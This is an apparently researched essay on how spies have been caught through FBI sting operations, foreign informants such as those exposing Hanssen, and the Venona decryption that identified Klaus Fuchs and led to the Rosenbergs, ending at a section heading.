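On 26 June agents watched him leave a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich at a spot in West Virginia, while his wife Diana appeared to keep lookout. The affidavit first identifies him at this point, so the sting probably revealed his identity as well as providing the proof. Until then he had hidden from outsiders by using encrypted email, the Tor network, which disguises a user's location, and Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace, but these precautions could not protect him from the person he was writing to.

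Agents could now watch him at home. Late one evening in August, he left his phone behind and went out for 40 minutes, during which "Alice" sent an email.

In July Toebbe had offered the rest of his files for a total of $5 million. He warned that American agents typically offered $10,000 or $20,000 as bait, and pointed out that the FBI's payments so far, $10,000 and then $20,000, fitted this pattern exactly. The FBI paid him another $70,000 in August. Agents arrested the couple on 9 October 2021, after he had left another card.

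Both pleaded guilty under agreements that capped his sentence at 17 and a half years and hers at three. USNI News' *Judge Rejects Plea Deal for Submarine Spy Couple* (2022) reported that the judge rejected the deal. They pleaded guilty again, and he received more than 19 years and she received more than 21, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

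The Navy's precautions seem to have missed him. He wrote that he had carried the papers past security checkpoints a few pages at a time over several years. He had learned the warning signs of an insider threat from his training and made sure to show none of them. His Top Secret clearance was renewed a week before he posted the package.

### Nathan Laatsch and the blacked-out identity cards

Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He knew more than most employees about how agencies look for insiders. In the spring of 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to object to the Trump administration's actions and offer classified documents. ClearanceJobs, citing The Washington Post, identifies the country as Germany.

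The FBI began its operation in March after receiving a tip, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information to foreign government*. The tip most likely came from the government that received the email, though investigators could have intercepted it.

To prove he was genuine, Laatsch had attached photographs of two of his government identity cards. He blacked out his name and face but left enough other details for investigators to identify him almost immediately from the first lead, whereas Toebbe had stayed anonymous for months.

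An undercover agent then wrote to Laatsch, and on 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia, with nine typed documents containing information classified as high as Top Secret. Between mid-April and mid-May, cameras at his workplace recorded him writing notes at his desk, tearing out the pages and stuffing them into his socks. Copying by hand would have kept his activity out of the print and download logs, and as a specialist in his division, he may well have had that in mind.

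The FBI left him in his job after learning his name, which allowed it to obtain much stronger proof but risked him passing something to a second buyer. If it had asked his employer to suspend him immediately, it would have had an email offering secrets but no delivery. Agents arrested him on 29 May, less than three months after the operation began. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

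### Earl Pitts and a visitor from Moscow

Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, first approached the Soviets in 1987, and nobody intercepted his offer. He was working against Soviet intelligence in New York when he wrote to an official at the Soviet mission to the United Nations whom his squad wrongly believed to be a senior KGB officer. The official gave the letter to the mission's security officer, then met Pitts at the New York Public Library and introduced him to a real KGB officer. Over the next five years, Pitts received or had set aside for him more than $224,000, according to Lambert's FBI affidavit, *United States v. Earl Edwin Pitts*.

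The official Pitts had approached, whose surname was Dzhikiya, later wanted to stay in the United States permanently and could offer Pitts's name in return, according to ClearanceJobs. He told the FBI about Pitts in 1995, eight years after the letter.

His word alone was a weak basis for a prosecution because he had something to gain. Agents studied Pitts's finances and travel, but Pitts had been inactive since 1992, when he moved to less sensitive work. Government Executive's *FBI Agent Charged With Spying* (1996) explains that the FBI needed a sting because there was no current spying to observe. The bureau also wanted to learn which operations Pitts had betrayed.

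On 26 August 1995 Dzhikiya came to Pitts's home and told him a guest from Moscow was waiting in the car. An hour later Pitts met the guest, an American undercover officer, at a Civil War battlefield. Pitts agreed to help and took $15,000. Over the next 16 months, according to the FBI, he made 22 deliveries and accepted a total of $65,000. He handed over secret documents and personal information about colleagues, and planned to smuggle a Russian technician into the FBI's training academy. The operation cost about $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Agent Arrested in Sting as Spy for Moscow*.

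The new deliveries proved that Pitts was willing to spy in 1995, but not that he had spied in 1987, so the FBI needed him to talk about the past. A supposed handler told Pitts to come to the place where Pitts had first asked to meet, and he remembered it. When the meeting fell through, he explained that the handler's colleague had waited in the wrong part of the library, which an innocent man would not have known. In a letter he never sent, Pitts also asked for money from "my account" to pay for an escape plan.

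The operation nearly failed more than once. Pitts found a surveillance device and so did not send that letter, yet he kept dealing with the supposed Russians. His wife Mary, a former FBI employee, became suspicious after the first visit. She found the undercover officer's instructions in her husband's office and took a copy to the FBI within days, not knowing that the FBI had written them. If she had confronted him instead, he might have stopped.

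Pitts pleaded guilty in 1997 and received a 27-year sentence. During questioning, he raised concerns about his colleague Robert Hanssen. The FBI did not act on them, and Hanssen kept spying until 2001.

### Victor Manuel Rocha's account of his own career

The FBI used a sting against Victor Manuel Rocha almost entirely to obtain admissions. Rocha had served on the National Security Council staff and as ambassador to Bolivia before leaving the State Department in 2002. The FBI had already received information that he was a Cuban agent when one of its undercover agents messaged him in November 2022, claiming to represent Cuban intelligence. In three meetings in Miami, Rocha described decades of work for Cuba and called the United States "the enemy".

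He pleaded guilty in April 2024 to acting as an agent of a foreign government and to a related conspiracy, and received 15 years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing particular secrets, which would have been hard to prove so long after he left government.

An entrapment defence would have been weak because the agent had only encouraged Rocha to talk about things he had already done. A more serious concern is that a retired man may exaggerate to impress a visitor, so investigators need to check his claims against his postings, travel and contacts. Pitts's knowledge of the library was useful partly because Dzhikiya could confirm it.

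### Are the people caught this way mostly inept?

Taylor and Snow were amazed at how bad many of the spies they studied were at *tradecraft*, the techniques for avoiding detection. One threw a package of secrets over the Soviet embassy's wall with a note asking for money, and the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department. Robert Haguewood told a stranger in a bar, an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell classified information to the Soviets.

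Such stories support the objection that stings mainly catch fools or people who would never have found a buyer, but mistakes do not always lead to detection. Pitts reached the KGB even though the man he wrote to was not in it. Ames paid for his house with money he could not explain, and kept his access for more than four years after moving in. Toebbe was cautious, but he was caught after Brazil passed on his letter. A volunteer's success can depend as much on who receives the offer as on the volunteer's skill.

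The people caught also varied greatly in what they could betray. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, worked on radar techniques that were hard to detect. He was in debt and offered information for $25,000 to someone working for the FBI who posed as a KGB agent. He later explained his offer by saying that he had no idea how to rob a bank. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 1985.

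| Person | Access | What he had done before the sting |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Tank manuals and parts | Telephoned the Soviet embassy |
| Cavanagh | Advanced radar research | Looked for a Soviet buyer |
| Toebbe | Submarine reactor designs | Sent a sample to Brazil |
| Laatsch | Top Secret intelligence | Offered secrets by email |
| Pitts | FBI operations against Soviet intelligence | Sold secrets to Moscow for five years |
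| Rocha | Diplomatic and White House information | Worked secretly for Cuba for decades |

Only Richardson fits the description of a low-level volunteer with little to sell. Pitts and Rocha had found foreign services without the FBI's help. Richardson had also found a plausible buyer, and might have reached it if the FBI had not intercepted his call.

The objection is stronger for Toebbe, because Brazil did not want to buy and few other friendly countries could have used his designs. But if the FBI had not acted on the letter Brazil gave it, an unidentified engineer would still have had thousands of pages of reactor documents for sale, and he might have overcome his scruples about selling them to Russia or China.

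These six cases show that stings can catch careful and well-placed insiders, including people whose employers had trained them to recognise spies. The cases come from a selective list, so they cannot show what proportion of stings catch people with valuable access.

The FBI is less likely to learn of an offer made to a hostile government, because a Russian official, for example, has little reason to report a genuine one. Toebbe and Laatsch both chose friendly governments, which are more likely than Moscow or Beijing to report an offer. An undercover operation can still catch someone who chooses an adversary. Jareh Dalke, who worked for the National Security Agency for less than a month in 2022, pleaded guilty to six counts of trying to send secrets to a Russian agent, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage*, but the supposed agent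 was an undercover FBI employee.

Spies who already have a handler are harder still to catch with a sting. They do not need to approach an embassy again, and they can ignore a stranger who does not know the agreed signals. Pitts trusted the guest from Moscow because Dzhikiya, the man Pitts had written to in 1987, brought him. The FBI could stage that visit only because Dzhikiya had changed sides.

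## Informants inside foreign intelligence services

Dzhikiya could expose Earl Pitts because he had been inside the Soviet mission when Pitts wrote to it. A foreign officer with such knowledge may become a *defector*, who leaves his service and tells another country what he knows, or an *informant*, who supplies information secretly. Some also sell documents or smuggle them out. *Treason 101* attributes about half of the arrests of cleared Americans to these sources and argues that a spy has no protection against them, however clever he is.

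However careful a spy is, he cannot control the records that a foreign service keeps about him. Its officers note what he delivered, what they paid him and where they left his packages, so that a new handler can take over and superiors can judge whether he is genuine. Translators, analysts and archivists also see parts of the file. The spy doesn't know who these people are, or which of them might inform on him because they need money or have lost faith in their government.

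Spies can also be exposed long after they stop spying. If the chance that someone betrays a spy's file is 3% a year, the cumulative chance is 26% after ten years and 46% after 20, even if the spy stopped after the first year. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, spent about 12 years copying notes from old files and hiding them at his country house. He offered the notes to British diplomats in 1992, and Britain brought him and the notes to safety. The notes helped expose Robert Lipka, a former NSA clerk whom the FBI arrested in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

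The notes also led to George Trofimoff, a retired US Army Reserve colonel arrested in 2000. A defector's handwritten copies would have been weak evidence in court, so the FBI used false-flag stings to get better proof against both Lipka and Trofimoff. Lipka pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Trofimoff. Melita Norwood, who had given British atomic research to Moscow, publicly admitted it in 1999 at 87, but prosecutors never charged her.

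### From a description to a name

Informants often know what a spy did but not his name. In August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, defected in Rome and described two American spies. One was a dismissed CIA trainee who had been due for a posting in Moscow, a description that fit almost no one but Edward Lee Howard. The FBI watched his home in New Mexico, but in September he jumped from a car his wife was driving, leaving a dummy in his seat to fool anyone following. He reached Moscow and never stood trial.

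The other man had worked for the NSA and visited the Soviet embassy in Washington in January 1980. The FBI had recorded his telephone calls to the embassy at the time but could not identify him. Once Yurchenko had linked him to the NSA, agents could play the recording to staff there, who recognised Ronald Pelton's voice. When the FBI questioned him that November, Pelton made damaging admissions that became the main evidence at his trial. He received a life sentence in 1986.

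Yurchenko could report only what his posts had allowed him to learn. He apparently did not know that Aldrich Ames, one of the CIA officers who debriefed him, was already working for the KGB. In November, Yurchenko walked out of a Washington restaurant and returned to the Soviet Union.

A source inside Chinese intelligence exposed Larry Wu-tai Chin, a retired CIA translator who had spied for China for about three decades. The source reportedly did not know Chin's name but had details of a trip he had made to Beijing. The FBI identified Chin by comparing those details with travel records. He admitted much of the spying when FBI agents questioned him in November 1985. A jury convicted him the following February, and he killed himself before sentencing.

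Michael Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who wrote anonymously to the Americans from 1958 and defected in January 1961, had seen documents that could only have come from Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6. Officials there reportedly blamed a burgled safe at first, but the list of people who had handled the documents eventually led them to George Blake. They had little evidence they could use in court, but when interrogators suggested that the Soviets had forced him to cooperate, Blake confessed and insisted that he had acted out of conviction. He received a 42-year sentence and escaped from prison in 1966.

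Each of these descriptions helped identify a spy because it included a detail that very few people shared, such as a cancelled posting or the dates of a journey. Much of the proof against Pelton, Chin and Blake then came from their own statements, and they would have been far harder to convict if they had said nothing.

### Robert Hanssen's precautions

Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence, so he knew better than most spies that an informant inside a foreign intelligence service could expose him, and he never told the Russians his name. The main public account of his case is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003).

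Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. In November 1979, eight months after moving to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He identified a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU and received at least $21,000. In the spring of 1981 his wife Bonnie found him reading a GRU message in their basement, and he broke off contact. He later said he had confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity.

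He started again in October 1985 with an anonymous letter to the KGB. For six years, using the name "Ramon Garcia", he exchanged packages with its officers at hidden sites, mostly in parks near his home in Virginia. He supplied thousands of pages and dozens of computer disks, including American plans for nuclear war, and received three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash. He stopped in December 1991, as the Soviet Union fell and the FBI and CIA began a new joint search for spies. He resumed in 1999.

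One of Robert Hanssen's first acts for the KGB was to send a letter naming people who might expose him. FBI agent Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* states that Hanssen betrayed three sources expressly for his own security. Two of them were Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, KGB officers secretly helping the FBI. Ames had already named both in June 1985, so Hanssen's letter confirmed what the KGB had heard. The Soviet authorities executed both men.

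### The warnings about Hanssen

The FBI had several chances to notice him.

| When | What happened | How the FBI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | He revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing | Colleagues informally tried to limit his access, but nobody made a record |
| August 1990 | His brother-in-law reported unexplained cash | A supervisor dismissed the report |
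| 1992–1994 | He broke into colleagues' computers, then claimed to be exposing a security flaw | Managers believed him |
| July 1993 | He told a GRU officer that he was an FBI agent and offered him documents | Agents investigated after a Russian protest, but did not identify him |
| 1995–2000 | He tried to install password-breaking software | A security manager accepted that he was connecting a colour printer |
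| From July 1997 | He searched FBI case files for his own name and address | Nobody audited the searches |

Hanssen's brother-in-law, FBI agent Mark Wauck, had heard that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 in her husband's dresser drawer. Wauck told a supervisor in Chicago about this and other incidents, though the two men later remembered the conversation very differently. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up, but no rule required the supervisor to pass the information on and no office existed to collect it. The cash could have had an innocent explanation, but an office that also knew of the 1993 approach or the computer break-in would have had more reason to ask about it.

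Hanssen's searches were the strongest warning. Pluta lists searches for "dead drop and Washington", Hanssen's street, and Foxstone, a park near his home where he exchanged packages. A curious employee might look up his own name, but few innocent agents would have searched for all three of these. An audit would have shown that Hanssen deserved investigation, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, but the FBI did not review search records unless someone had already made an allegation.

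Other agents directed suspicion at the FBI as a whole. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reports that Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent who had studied the Pitts case, urged the bureau in February 1999 to look within its own ranks. Pitts had excellent access to FBI secrets, but Moscow had shown little interest in using it, so Kimmel inferred that the Russians already had someone better placed. They might have just been cautious with Pitts, but Pitts's own warning about Hanssen supported Kimmel's inference. Kimmel says he learned in reply that an authority in the bureau was "99.9 percent sure" it had no spy.

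### Why the FBI suspected Brian Kelley

By then the FBI was sure that the spy worked for the CIA. Its main suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had helped uncover suspicious contacts between Felix Bloch, a State Department official, and Soviet intelligence. Someone had alerted the KGB, which warned Bloch, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Kelley told CBS News that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the Bloch inquiry and that investigators had ruled out the others.

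Hanssen had betrayed the Bloch inquiry. Much of what the FBI believed about its unknown spy was accurate. The spy knew about Bloch and other compromised cases, and he used Nottoway Park in Vienna, Virginia, near Kelley's home. Agents asked one of Kelley's friends whether Kelley had talked about diamonds or gone to strip clubs, and both subjects were relevant to Hanssen. But the agents were looking for the spy only at the CIA, although the secrets could also have leaked from the FBI.

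The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considered the initial choice of suspect understandable. Some of the information pointed to the CIA, and the FBI had just caught Ames there. The FBI's records made the error harder to correct. In 1986 and 1987, a task force examining the loss of Motorin and Martynov found that document controls were too poor to establish which FBI employees had known about them. The access lists that had helped to find Ames covered the CIA, so the suspects came from the agency that could identify who had read its files. In the search that ended with Hanssen, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

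A simple calculation shows how much depended on that choice. Suppose investigators examine 100 CIA officers, the real spy would fit all the clues, and each innocent officer has a 2% chance of fitting them by coincidence. They find exactly one match. The chance that they have the right person depends on how likely the spy was to be at the CIA in the first place:

| Chance that the spy works for the CIA | Chance that the one match is the spy |
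|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% |

The evidence against the suspect is the same in all three rows. If the investigators are nearly certain they have the right agency, they will be nearly certain they have the right man, even though they have learned nothing more about him.

Later tests could have corrected the mistake. Kelley passed an FBI polygraph. An agent posing as a Russian then came to his door, warned him of danger and offered to help him leave the country. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. According to his lawyer, investigators treated both results as signs that he was an exceptionally good spy. A clever spy might have passed the polygraph and recognised the trick, but investigators could not reasonably treat passing these tests as evidence of guilt if they would have treated failing them the same way.

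These results should have reduced their suspicion, perhaps from 67% to about 14%. That estimate uses the National Research Council's optimistic figures, on which 84% of innocent people and 20% of spies would pass a polygraph at the sensitive threshold. It also assumes that 90% of innocent officers and 30% of spies would report the visitor, and that the two results were independent. The true reduction might be smaller, since a trained spy could have beaten both tests, but suspicion should have risen only if spies were more likely than innocent people to pass the polygraph and report the visitor.

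Investigators confronted Kelley in August 1999 with a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park found in his home. They believed it marked places where he left packages, but it was his jogging map. CBS News reports that eight of the roughly 25 investigators thought he was telling the truth. The CIA nevertheless suspended him with pay, and he spent about 18 months at home. Agents told his sisters, daughters and colleagues that he was a Russian spy, and his lawyer says they threatened him with charges that carried the death penalty.

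The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report asking whether it could prosecute him. Several senior managers doubted the case, but the report concealed those doubts, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General.

The investigation also helped bring Hanssen back to spying. In the spring of 1999 he came across its files on the FBI computer system and learned the CIA suspect's name within a day. He later said he wanted to save the man by warning Moscow, and that the case gave him the excitement he craved. He was also badly in debt. In July he wrote to the Russians again, and the next month they paid him $50,000.

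David Szady, who led the search, told CBS News that each time investigators looked at the FBI, the information led them back to the CIA. He also said the bureau could not examine every employee's finances merely because it might have a spy. That is a fair objection to searching the whole workforce, but it doesn't explain why the FBI, which had a specific set of betrayed cases to compare, examined none of its own people who had known about them.

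### The file from Moscow

The FBI eventually looked for a Russian who could identify the spy. Investigators approached several disaffected intelligence veterans in the autumn of 2000, according to Time's *The FBI Spy*. In LAist's radio interview *Robert Hanssen a brief history*, Boghardt says that one of them had access to Hanssen's file at KGB headquarters and that the FBI paid $7 million. The Inspector General's public summary states only that the FBI received information identifying Hanssen in late 2000, and does not confirm the purchase or the price.

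The KGB's file did not name the spy, because the KGB had never known his name. It did include a recording of a telephone call of about two minutes between him and a KGB officer on 18 August 1986. The investigators expected to hear Kelley. When they did not, some suggested that Kelley had used an intermediary, until someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

The Russian source also supplied a plastic bag in which the spy had wrapped a package. Time reports that FBI technicians found two fingerprints on it and matched both to Hanssen's in the bureau's personnel files. Two people who had worked with him for years also told investigators that the recorded voice was his. They could have been mistaken, particularly if they knew whom agents suspected, so the fingerprints were stronger evidence.

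The information cleared Kelley in November 2000, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. Hanssen was due to retire the following April, so the FBI had little time to catch him in the act. It offered him a senior post at headquarters, where agents could watch him more easily, and he started on 13 January 2001. They found letters to the Russians on a memory card in his briefcase and secret documents in his car. On 12 February they found a package containing $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, photocopied the contents and put it back.

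Hanssen's refusal to give the KGB his name had protected him for years, but material the KGB kept exposed him. Agents arrested him on 18 February after he left a package in a park. CBS News' *Robert Hanssen, former FBI agent convicted of spying for Russia* reported that he pleaded guilty in July, received a life sentence in 2002 and died in 2023.

### Wen Ho Lee and a secret with many possible sources

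The investigation of Wen Ho Lee began with evidence that a secret had been lost, but no description of a suspect. In 1995 a man from China gave the CIA documents that included accurate details of the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles. Some American scientists already suspected from Chinese nuclear tests that China had learned about the design. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man, although his purpose remains unclear.

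Energy Department investigators looked for people at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, who had worked on the warhead and travelled to China. In 1996 they named Lee and his wife as their main suspects. There were reasons to question Lee, who had telephoned a scientist the FBI suspected of helping China in 1982 and had failed to report a 1988 meeting with Chinese weapons scientists.

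These facts justified some inquiry into Lee, but they did not connect him with the W-88. The details in the Chinese document had also gone to hundreds of recipients in other laboratories, the armed forces and defence companies. The FBI nevertheless accepted the Energy Department's conclusion that the loss had occurred at Los Alamos. Suppose there was a 70% chance that a spy had supplied the details, and a 50% chance that any such spy worked at Los Alamos. The chance that a spy there had supplied them would then be only 35%, before considering which employee it was.

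Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators had passed over people with similar access and travel who were not of Chinese descent. Officials denied that ethnicity had determined their choice of suspect. Travel to China would have been a poor way to choose among scientists, since the laboratory had approved many such visits.

Investigators later found that Lee had copied large amounts of nuclear weapons code to an unsecured network and portable tapes. This was a serious security violation, but it was not evidence that he had given China the W-88. A grand jury indicted him in December 1999 on 59 counts of mishandling information, and he spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. An FBI agent whose testimony had helped keep him in jail admitted that part of that testimony was wrong.

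In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. The government and five news organisations later paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him. Nobody has publicly established how China obtained the details of the warhead.

In Kelley's case, the FBI was right that a spy had betrayed its secrets to Moscow, but wrong about where he worked. In Lee's case, investigators had not established that there was a spy at Los Alamos. In both, investigators drew up a list of suspects to organise the search, then came to treat the list as a reason to believe that the culprit was on it. One safeguard is to write down at the start who has been left off the list and why, and to decide before each test which result would count in the suspect's favour. Another is to have colleagues outside the team build the best case against someone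 else. Kelley later lectured to intelligence agencies on the danger of settling on the wrong person.

### When there is no informant

Catching a spy through an informant requires someone who has the right knowledge, wants to help and can find a safe way to do so. Goleniewski and Mitrokhin volunteered, and Mitrokhin had copied files for years before any Western service heard of him. The FBI found the Russian who sold it evidence against Hanssen only in 2000, about 21 years after Hanssen first approached the GRU. A large payment may improve the odds of getting such help, but the buyer needs something it can check independently, such as a fingerprint.

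A spy in counterintelligence may also betray the informant first, as Ames and Hanssen did. The method therefore works less well against an officer who reads informants' reports than against a clerk selling naval manuals, who would not know about an informant in Moscow's embassy.

Informants are also useful only against the services they know. Herbig found that Americans who began spying after 1990 passed information to a wider range of recipients than earlier spies, most of whom had dealt with the Soviet Union or Russia. Even an excellent source in Moscow would probably have known nothing about Abraham Lemma's dealings with Ethiopia. To cover all the likely buyers, an agency would need sources in many more services, including those of friendly governments, where recruiting an informant could damage the relationship.

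## Decrypted messages and the case of Klaus Fuchs

A government can also find spies by reading the messages that foreign intelligence officers send home, without recruiting anyone in their service. During the Second World War, the Soviet service later called the KGB protected its messages with a cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules, but Moscow broke one of them through a production mistake. Over the next four decades, a secret American project later named Venona recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages. They exposed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb.

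### How a one-time pad works

Soviet clerks encrypted each message in two steps. First, they used a codebook to replace each word or phrase with a number called a code group. Then they added a second number from a *one-time pad*, a booklet of random digits that only the sender and the recipient had. They added each digit separately without carrying, so 7 + 9 gave 6.

Suppose the code group for "scientist" is 2741 and the next number on the pad is 5918. The clerk adds them digit by digit, without carrying, and sends 7659. The recipient subtracts 5918 digit by digit, without borrowing, gets 2741 and looks it up. Neither of them uses that page again.

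Someone who intercepts 7659 cannot work out the word, even with a stolen codebook. The word might be "tomorrow", because its code group, 0492, combined with the pad number 7267 would also have produced 7659. Each of the 10,000 possible code groups has exactly one pad number that fits. If the pad is random, each of those pad numbers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, so intercepting 7659 makes each word no more or less likely than it was before. A faster computer would not help, since trying every pad number would produce every entry in the codebook.

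This protection fails if two messages use the same page. Suppose a Soviet trade office, with its own codebook, sends the word "aluminium":

| | KGB message | Trade message |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 2741 | 3086 |
| Pad number | 5918 | 5918 |
| Number sent | 7659 | 8994 |

Subtracting the second number sent from the first gives 9765, which is also the difference between 2741 and 3086. The pad number has cancelled out:

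(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂

An analyst who guesses that the trade message has 3086 at this point can add it to 9765 and get the KGB's code group, 2741. A wrong guess of 5512 would give 4277. The analyst cannot tell from a single result which guess is right, but over a whole page, correct guesses produce code groups that recur in other KGB messages, while wrong ones produce mostly nonsense.

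### How the codebreakers found the duplicated pages

Benson (1995) explains the mistake in an internal history for the National Security Agency. Some time after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the KGB centre that made pads for the whole government printed a second set of some pages, probably because of the wartime emergency. It then issued the two sets to different organisations. KGB officers in New York might have the same page as the Soviet purchasing commission in Washington, which ordered American war supplies. Hatch (2022) points out in *Venona* that the users had no way of noticing the duplication.

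The US Army began studying the messages in February 1943 at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking centre in Virginia. It assigned two people, including Gene Grabeel, who had recently been a schoolteacher. That autumn Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found the first weakness in the trade messages.

By the end of 1944 the team had about 150,000 messages, which made more than 11 billion possible pairs. Because trade messages often began with predictable phrases, analysts could subtract a likely opening from each one and record the resulting guesses at pad numbers on punched cards.

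The KGB then made the search easier by changing its procedure. From 1 May 1944 its messages included the first number on the pad page, unencrypted, to show the recipient which page to use. In November the codebreakers Cecil Phillips and Genevieve Feinstein worked out what this number was, and colleagues began looking for it among the guesses from the trade messages. Within days they had found several hundred duplicated pages. Benson suggests that the KGB may have made the change because of a leak about the American work, but cannot establish this.

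Matching two messages still gave only code groups, and nobody at Arlington Hall had the KGB's codebook. Trade messages listed goods and quantities in a regular order, which made their text easier to guess. The linguist Meredith Gardner then worked out what the KGB's code groups meant from how they recurred. In December 1946 he read part of a two-year-old message naming leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. After four years of work, the team knew the meaning of only about 3.5% of the codebook.

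How much the codebreakers could read depended on how many pages Moscow had duplicated. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), they could read at least part of 49% of the messages the KGB sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. Benson's figures suggest that Arlington Hall had collected around 850,000 Soviet messages of all kinds by the end of 1949, of which only about 30,000 involved duplicated pages.

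### From a cover name to Klaus Fuchs

KGB officers referred to their sources by cover names. One source on the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, was called REST and later CHARLES. The messages that identified him dated from June to November 1944, and Arlington Hall broke most of them in 1948 and 1949.

In one decrypted message, the New York officers reported that REST had supplied part of a paper on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The message contained enough detail for investigators to find the paper, which Fuchs had written. That made him an obvious suspect, but colleagues who had copies could have passed it on. Other messages indicated that the source might leave the United States and had a sister living there, and Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts.

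*Klaus Fuchs*, published by MI5, the British security service, describes how investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist, who was innocent. Benson dates the identification of Fuchs to 25 August 1949, four days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in the 1930s, fled to Britain in 1933 and begun work on the British bomb project in 1941. He went to America with a British team in 1943. When he returned in 1946 to a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, MI5 reviewed his record, including allegations of earlier communist activity, and found nothing incriminating.

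MI5 also says it intercepted his letters and telephone calls from July 1949, so he must already have been a suspect before the date Benson gives. MI5 heard nothing useful. In his confession, published by The National Archives as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had last handed over information in February or March of 1949, so the surveillance began too late to catch him doing it.

### Getting a confession

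The decrypts had supplied the first lead and identified Fuchs, but prosecutors could not show them to a court without revealing that the Americans were reading Soviet messages. Dismissing Fuchs would have stopped him learning more secrets, but he could then have taken what he knew to Moscow. Coldspur's *Liverpool University*, by an independent historian, argues that fear of such defections made it hard for officials to encourage suspected atomic scientists to leave.

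MI5 therefore sent William Skardon, a former police officer, to question him. Fuchs had asked the authorities at Harwell whether it was a problem that his father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, which gave Skardon an excuse to visit. Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs* dates their first interview to 21 December 1949 and says Skardon asked him that day whether he had been in contact with a Soviet representative in New York. Fuchs answered, "I don't think so." MI5 describes a gentler approach over several months, but if Crime Library's date is right, the questioning took only about five weeks.

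At a later interview, Skardon urged Fuchs to clear his conscience. According to Skardon's report, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *William Skardon*, Fuchs replied, "I will never be persuaded by you to talk." At lunch, Fuchs seemed preoccupied. He then suggested they hurry back to his house, where he admitted spying since 1942. He signed a statement on 27 January 1950.

Police arrested Fuchs in February. On 1 March he pleaded guilty to four offences under the Official Secrets Act and received 14 years, the maximum. The National Archives notes in its description of the MI5 files that the conviction rested solely on his confession, because the investigation itself had produced no evidence. If he had kept denying that he was a spy, he would probably have lost his job but avoided prison.

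The decrypts also provided a check on Fuchs's confession. According to NSA, Soviet military intelligence officers in London mentioned renewed contact with him in an August 1941 message, earlier than the start date he gave Skardon.

### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs had known his American courier only as "Raymond". The FBI came to suspect Harry Gold, a chemist it had questioned in an earlier espionage inquiry. Gold claimed never to have been to Santa Fe, New Mexico, where he had met Fuchs, but in May 1950 agents searching his home found a map of the city. He confessed, and Fuchs recognised him from photographs.

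Gold also remembered collecting information in Albuquerque in 1945 from a soldier who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. This led the FBI to David Greenglass, a machinist, who confessed in June 1950. Greenglass named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, as the man who had recruited him. Rosenberg denied everything, but Greenglass and his wife testified against him. A jury convicted Julius and his wife Ethel in 1951, and the government executed both in 1953.

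Gardner had found traces of Rosenberg in 1947, under the cover names ANTENNA and LIBERAL, and knew that LIBERAL's wife was called Ethel. But the FBI did not know who he was, and in late 1949 its candidates still included another engineer, Joel Barr. One reason may have been a gap in a message from May 1944. Gardner thought a passage in the message described ANTENNA, but when the codebreakers recovered 24 missing code groups in June 1950, they realised that ANTENNA was describing a friend. By the time the FBI told Gardner that month that ANTENNA was probably Rosenberg, Greenglass had confessed.

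Former codebreakers told Benson that Army intelligence had named Rosenberg before the FBI did. Even if that is right, the confessions supplied the evidence for his trial.

Keeping the decrypts secret could also hurt a defendant. Greenglass testified that Ethel had typed up his notes, but decades later he said he had no memory of that. In one decrypted message, the KGB's New York officers reported that Ethel knew about her husband's work but did not work herself because of poor health. The jury never saw this message. Its wording is ambiguous and would not have cleared her of helping him, but her lawyers could have used it to argue that she was not an active spy.

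### Theodore Hall, whom nobody charged

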